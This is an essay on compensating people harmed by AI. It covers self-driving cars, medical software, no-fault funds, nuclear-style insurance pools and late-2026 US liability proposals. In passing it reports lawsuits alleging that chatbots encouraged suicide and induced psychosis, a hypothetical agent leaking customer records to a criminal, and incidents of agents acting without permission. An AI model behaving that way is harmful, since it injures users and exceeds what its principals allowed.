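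Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars in London on 3 September 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that each car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. The 2018 Act does not treat a car as driving itself if a person needs to monitor it. A cyclist hit by one of these cars would therefore have to show that the human driver was careless, even if the software was steering.

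A second law, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, creates a system for authorising driverless vehicles and licensing the companies that run them. The part on passenger services came into force in May 2026, and the rest is due in late 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Until then, companies can run pilots without a driver. The department will add vehicles from successful applications to the 2018 Act's list, and it requires their insurance to cover the insurer's liability under that Act. Britain's first driverless service should therefore bring the insurer-first rule into use.

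That could happen soon. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that several companies hoped to launch driverless services before the end of 2026. They need a government permit and the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In early September, Popa found that no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London.

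### When medical software misses a cancer

Medicine raises a different problem, because a professional usually stands between the software and the patient. Suppose a hospital's software marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a year later the patient learns that the scan showed a tumour.

The radiologist is liable only if a reasonable colleague would have acted differently, and relying on an approved tool with a good record may well be reasonable. The hospital is liable for careless staff, but if the radiologist was not careless, the patient has to show that the hospital chose or maintained the software badly. The developer can argue that the radiologist made the final decision, and that software that finds most tumours is not defective just because it missed one. In the United States, the strictest form of federal approval also blocks many claims against a device's manufacturer,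 although most medical AI reaches the market by easier routes that generally give no such protection.

*Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) includes a special no-fault system among several possible reforms, alongside changes to the standard of care, insurance and regulation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) argues more broadly that AI is an additional reason to adopt no-fault compensation for medical errors in general. Covering all errors is more practical than a fund for AI alone because nobody has to decide, for example, whether the software or the radiologist was to blame for a missed tumour.

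The Nordic countries already have schemes that pay patients for avoidable injuries, whether or not anyone was careless. In Denmark, a patient qualifies if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and so avoided the injury. The scheme also covers injuries caused by failures of medical equipment, injuries that another equally effective treatment would probably have prevented, and complications so rare and severe that a patient should not have to bear them.

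The Danish test is met if an experienced radiologist would have seen the tumour, even if this radiologist reasonably trusted the software. The patient must still show that the delay probably made her illness worse. If no specialist would have seen the tumour, she would have to argue that the software's error was an equipment failure, and that argument is less certain to succeed. The comparison with a human specialist will also become less useful if software outperforms specialists. A hospital could then use an inferior program and cause injuries that a better one would have avoided, but the test would not be met because no human doctor would have done better.

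Sweden's no-fault scheme for patient injuries requires healthcare providers to carry insurance, and patients remain free to sue. Unless the insurer can recover its money from the developer, providers bear the cost of injuries caused by faulty software. A country that copied the scheme for medical AI would need to decide whether developers should contribute.

### Funds for AI in general

Other proposals would cover AI systems of every kind. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) addresses the rule that people are usually liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Under that rule, a victim may have no claim if a system that learns causes harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The paper proposes guarantee schemes, at least partly funded by industry, for claims that are impossible or extremely hard to win in court. The idea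 comes from financial regulation, where guarantee schemes repay depositors when a bank fails.

Such a scheme could pay even where nobody was legally liable, so it would suit the unexplained bicycle accident. But a deposit guarantee pays out when a bank fails, and the bank's records show what each customer is owed. No comparable event shows that a lawsuit over an AI injury is too hard to win. The scheme would have to either make victims sue and lose first, which would defeat much of its purpose, or judge the strength of lawsuits that nobody had brought. Erdélyi and Erdélyi discuss the idea in general terms, across several legal systems, and do not design a claims procedure.

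Tran proposes a narrower, state-backed scheme, modelled on vaccine programmes, for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Such a scheme is needed because the EU's AI Act leaves companies in a sandbox liable under ordinary law for harm to outsiders, who then face the usual difficulties of proof.

A sandbox would also make a fund easier to run. The regulator knows which systems are taking part and what they are for, and it can require companies to keep records and pay a fee before they start. These advantages end when a product leaves the sandbox for general sale, which is when it can injure the most people.

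### How far does the vaccine model fit?

Since at least 2013, people have proposed a compensation programme for driverless-car injuries modelled on the vaccine programme. Kevin Funkhouser did so that year in an article that Abraham and Rabin cite. The vaccine programme relies on its injury table, which works only for a stable product with known patterns of injury.

A fund for driverless cars may not need such a table. It is often unclear whether a vaccine caused an illness, but when a car hits a cyclist and breaks her hip, the cause of the injury is clear. A no-fault fund does not need to know why the car hit her. Some cases would be harder, such as when a cyclist swerves away from a driverless car and falls without being touched, or when a cyclist's back begins to hurt a week after an accident. But records from the car and ordinary medical evidence should settle many of these.

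A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is a much harder case. Even under a no-fault fund, the family would have to show that the chatbot caused the death. Suicide usually has several causes, such as illness, bereavement or debt, and some people turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. Research might show that certain kinds of chatbot use raise the risk of suicide on average, but that would not identify which deaths chatbots caused.

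A table could presume that a chatbot caused any suicide within, say, 30 days of a conversation. Because so many people use chatbots, this would cover many deaths that chatbots had nothing to do with. The product is also not stable, since a developer can change a chatbot several times a year and each conversation is different. The best evidence would be the conversations themselves, so the fund would have to read them and judge each death separately. The developer or the government would argue the other side, much as in a lawsuit, but fault would not be at issue.

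Data breaches would also be hard for a fund to compensate. Suppose an AI agent working for a shop sends its customers' records to a criminal. Even if the logs show exactly what happened, many customers will lose nothing, and one who suffers a fraud six months later may have had the same details stolen elsewhere. The loss is also financial, which the vaccine programme and New Zealand's accident scheme were not designed to cover. A fund could avoid tracing each loss by paying every affected customer a small fixed sum, but a customer who lost her savings would then get the same amount as one who lost nothing.

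## Would a fund work better than strict liability and insurance, and could it pay for a catastrophe?

A replacement fund would probably pay more victims than strict liability backed by compulsory insurance. But it would pay many of them less, and it could weaken companies' reasons to prevent injuries, depending on how it set its levy. Neither arrangement could cover the largest catastrophes without public money.

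### What victims would gain and lose

Even under strict liability with compulsory insurance, victims must identify a defendant and prove causation, and under product liability they must also prove a defect. A fund helps most when a victim cannot do one of these. If the only difficulty is that nobody can trace the machine, a gap-filling fund for those cases is enough, and other victims can keep the right to sue.

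Supporters also expect funds to be faster and cheaper, since nobody has to argue about defects. Existing funds are quick when the cause of an injury is obvious, as with most accidents in New Zealand, but disputed vaccine petitions take years. Insurers can be quick too. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, they advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. However, the last of the lawsuits over the accident did not end until 2003.

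A fund would make companies' costs predictable, because they would know the levy in advance. Insurance can do the same if insurers will sell it, but *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that the lack of cover could hold back the technology. A fund can operate even if insurers won't sell cover, and it can start as soon as the government collects the levy.

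Victims with strong cases would lose the most, because funds usually limit payments. Congress set the vaccine programme's limit for pain and suffering in 1986 and has never raised it. Abraham and Rabin propose optional extra cover, and Pearl proposes letting victims refuse the fund's offer. Either would help some of these victims, but companies' costs would become less predictable as more victims refused.

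A fund could also leave the public knowing less about what went wrong. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recounts that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that the companies' chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Lawsuits like these can force a company to hand over internal documents, which a no-fault fund would have little reason to request.

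Courts are not very good at finding the causes of harm either. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) point out in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of the causes. A fund could do better if it collected safety data from companies, as Pearl's would.

The companies paying the levy might also lobby for a low rate and narrow eligibility. Compulsory insurance faces a similar objection, because insurers would have a reason to lobby against wider liability. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, replies that a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of the insurance lobby's influence. This finding is less reassuring for a fund, because one agency with one levy is easier to influence than thousands of courts. A hostile minister can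 also unsettle a fund, as the vaccine programme's recent troubles show.

### How a shared levy weakens incentives

The most serious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Trout argues that national compensation funds create more of it than any other form of insurance, and that they make sense only alongside strict regulation. Trout's example is the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. But American law still makes the polluter liable and lets the fund recover its costs, so the argument applies much better to a fund that replaces liability and charges a flat levy.

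Suppose ten equal firms share the cost of a fund equally, and one of them could spend $5 million on a precaution that would cut the harm it causes by $8 million. If strict liability made the firm pay for all the harm it caused, the precaution would be worth buying because it would save the firm $8 million in damages. Under an equal levy, all ten firms would share that saving, so the firm would get back only $0.8 million and would not spend the money.

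Now suppose the fund experience-rates part of the cost, charging a share *e* to the firm that caused the harm and splitting the rest equally. The firm's saving, in millions of dollars, is then 8*e* + 0.8(1 − *e*), which exceeds 5 when *e* is above about 58%.

| Share of cost experience-rated | Firm's saving | Worth spending $5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.8 million | No |
| 25% | $2.6 million | No |
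| 50% | $4.4 million | No |
| 75% | $6.2 million | Yes |
| 100% | $8.0 million | Yes |

If only three firms shared the fund, the threshold would fall to about 44%, because each would pay a third of the pooled cost itself. This could matter for the largest AI models, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

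The example overstates how well strict liability works, because real victims often do not sue, or sue and fail to prove their case. If they recovered only half of their losses, the precaution would save the firm $4 million and the firm would again do nothing. A fund that paid every victim in full and experience-rated 60% of the cost would give the firm a stronger incentive. But limits on payments would weaken that incentive. If the fund paid only 70% of each loss, it would have to experience-rate about 88% of its costs to make the precaution worthwhile for the firm.

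Like a levy, a flat insurance premium gives firms little reward for being careful and makes safe firms subsidise dangerous ones. Compulsory insurance therefore gives better incentives than a fund only if insurers can tell safe firms from dangerous ones. Insurers have more reason than a fund to try, because an insurer that charges too little loses its own money, while a fund can ask the government to raise the levy.

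### Why it is hard to rate AI companies

When disasters are rare, a developer's record is weak evidence of how safe it is. Suppose one developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1% chance. After ten years, the more dangerous developer has an 82% chance of a clean record, compared with 90% for the safer one. A levy based on past disasters would probably be the same for both.

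AI systems also change too quickly for old records to be of much use. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, drawing on the history of cyber insurance, doubt that insurers will be able to price the risk of individual AI developers. Trout accepts the difficulty but replies that insurers can still charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale or in riskier sectors. Such pricing would discourage a company from deploying as much but, like a levy on each mile driven, would not reward it for being more careful.

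Another way is to rate companies on inspections and tests instead of accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that insures US reactors, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts premiums according to what they find. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses this example to argue for compulsory insurance. Trout and colleagues suggest pricing AI cover partly on performance tests and attempts to make a system misbehave.

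Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. This would give a fund some idea of how much money it needed, but would not necessarily show which developer was most likely to cause a disaster.

A fund could use the same tests to set discounts. In the ten-firm example, a discount of just over $4.2 million for installing the precaution would make it worth buying, even without experience rating. The fund would have to check that the precaution worked, but companies might prepare for the test without becoming much safer.

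Recourse would also help. If the fund recovered its money from the responsible firm in some share of cases, the effect would be the same as experience-rating that share. To reach 58%, the fund would have to win in more than half of cases, and it would probably lose, as a British car insurer would, whenever nobody could explain the accident.

### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

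A single catastrophic accident could cost more than the company responsible is worth. The United States has had an arrangement for such accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations. The Act provides money in two layers (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025).

The owner of each plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay this charge only after such an accident. It could raise about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge would bring the total, including the site's insurance, to roughly $16.3 billion.

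The industry is not liable for damages from the accident beyond that amount. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify a source for that money. Victims might also have to wait for the $15 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full charge would take more than six years.

No accident has yet reached the second layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply to each reactor separately.

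Price-Anderson is a strict liability scheme with pooled funding, not a pure no-fault fund. Victims still claim damages from the nuclear plant's owner, and a court decides what they are owed if the two sides cannot agree. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the accident caused their loss.

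The second layer has the same flaw as an equal levy, because once the damage exceeds $500 million, the owner of a single reactor pays only about 1% of the extra cost of its own accident. Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that a cap on what the industry pays does not limit the harm itself. But owners have other reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy a very expensive plant and federal inspectors can shut down an unsafe one.

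Many other countries follow treaties that make a nuclear plant's operator alone liable, without proof of fault. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists amounts that vary widely. In France, the operator pays up to €700 million, the state brings the total to €1.2 billion, and the countries in a supplementary treaty jointly add €300 million. Germany sets no limit on liability and requires financial security of €2.5 billion for a power station. Mexico limits liability to 100 million pesos, or roughly $6 million.

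### A nuclear-style pool for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) applies the nuclear model to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for events that caused, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses, and would have to insure against them. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not, for example, the business using the model. This differs from exclusive remedy, which takes away the victim's right to sue.

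Trout also proposes capping liability so that insurers could afford to offer cover. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only make them do less, but the paper offers no data for that figure. Doing less might be the right response to a technology that could cause more than $200 billion of damage.

In the 2025 paper, Trout proposes requiring only the few leading developers to carry insurance, for at least $2 billion each and only against named catastrophes. They could not use their own subsidiaries as insurers. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the maximum payout. Above $500 million, the market would probably fail.

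Trout therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. If they did not, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool. A mutual's members pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other. American nuclear companies have a mutual, and its members must belong to an industry body that inspects their plants. When that body's warnings about one power company were ignored, it passed them to the company's board and the regulator, and the company's two top executives were dismissed as a result.

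In September 2026 Trout, Kvist and Dattani took the idea further by proposing a mutual for frontier AI companies that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents and certifies their safety. The company could gain if governments or developers rely more on insurance and safety standards. Trout says the company did not fund the 2025 paper, which reached much the same conclusion.

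Other proposals would add further layers of funding. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, backed by a shared industry pool and then by federal reinsurance, under which the government would cover part of the largest losses. Friedman's plan, published by Lawfare, would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. The company at fault would pay first, so it would keep a strong incentive to be careful until it ran out of money. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the plan would also give rival companies a financial reason to monitor and cooperate with one another. AI Frontiers favours catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

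### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The comparison with nuclear power works better for AI models that a few large companies run on their own computers than for models that developers publish. A nuclear regulator knows where every reactor is and who owns it, but anyone can copy a published model, and another company can modify it and run it in a different country. If a modified copy caused a disaster three years later, a pool would have to decide whether the original developer was responsible, and whoever modified the model might never have paid into it.

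There are also far fewer AI companies to share the cost. If five developers each paid the nuclear charge of $158 million, they would raise $790 million. They would have to pay $3 billion each to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion, and $20 billion each to cover a $100 billion disaster. They would need this money just when customers were leaving and governments were perhaps suspending their products. The nuclear industry has a milder version of this problem, since Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima.

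Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. They think covering losses on this scale would take several sources of money, including a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and government support. For something like an engineered pandemic, no pool could pay more than a fraction of the victims' losses, and prevention would matter much more than compensation.

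A disaster could also cross borders. Under the nuclear treaties, the courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear the claims. That location is less clear if an American model running in Ireland disables hospitals in Kenya. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, uses both the vaccine and nuclear schemes as templates for an international system, but doubts that one will come soon. Governments that see AI as a race are reluctant to share its costs. Tran also questions why taxpayers should financially back private AI companies when their products, unlike vaccines or clean energy, may not clearly benefit the public.

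### The American debate in late 2026

In the United States, officials and legislators were mostly discussing liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). On 9 October a new White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. But Eastland notes that few precedents establish who must pay when an AI agent causes damage or how careful its developer has to be.

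Several proposals would make such cases easier to win. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A Senate discussion draft from March would impose a duty of care on both developers and the businesses that use their systems (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act would let people bring product liability claims against developers for defective designs and missing warnings (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

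Strict liability was also gaining support after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without permission. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) warns that it might not work and could discourage companies from publishing their models. Strict liability might also push AI companies to compete with their own customers, because a developer that has to pay for harm customers cause with its model may prefer to offer the service itself.

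The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would treat the most advanced AI models as products and allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. That would help if one of the companies had gone bankrupt, but not if the damage exceeded what they could all pay together.
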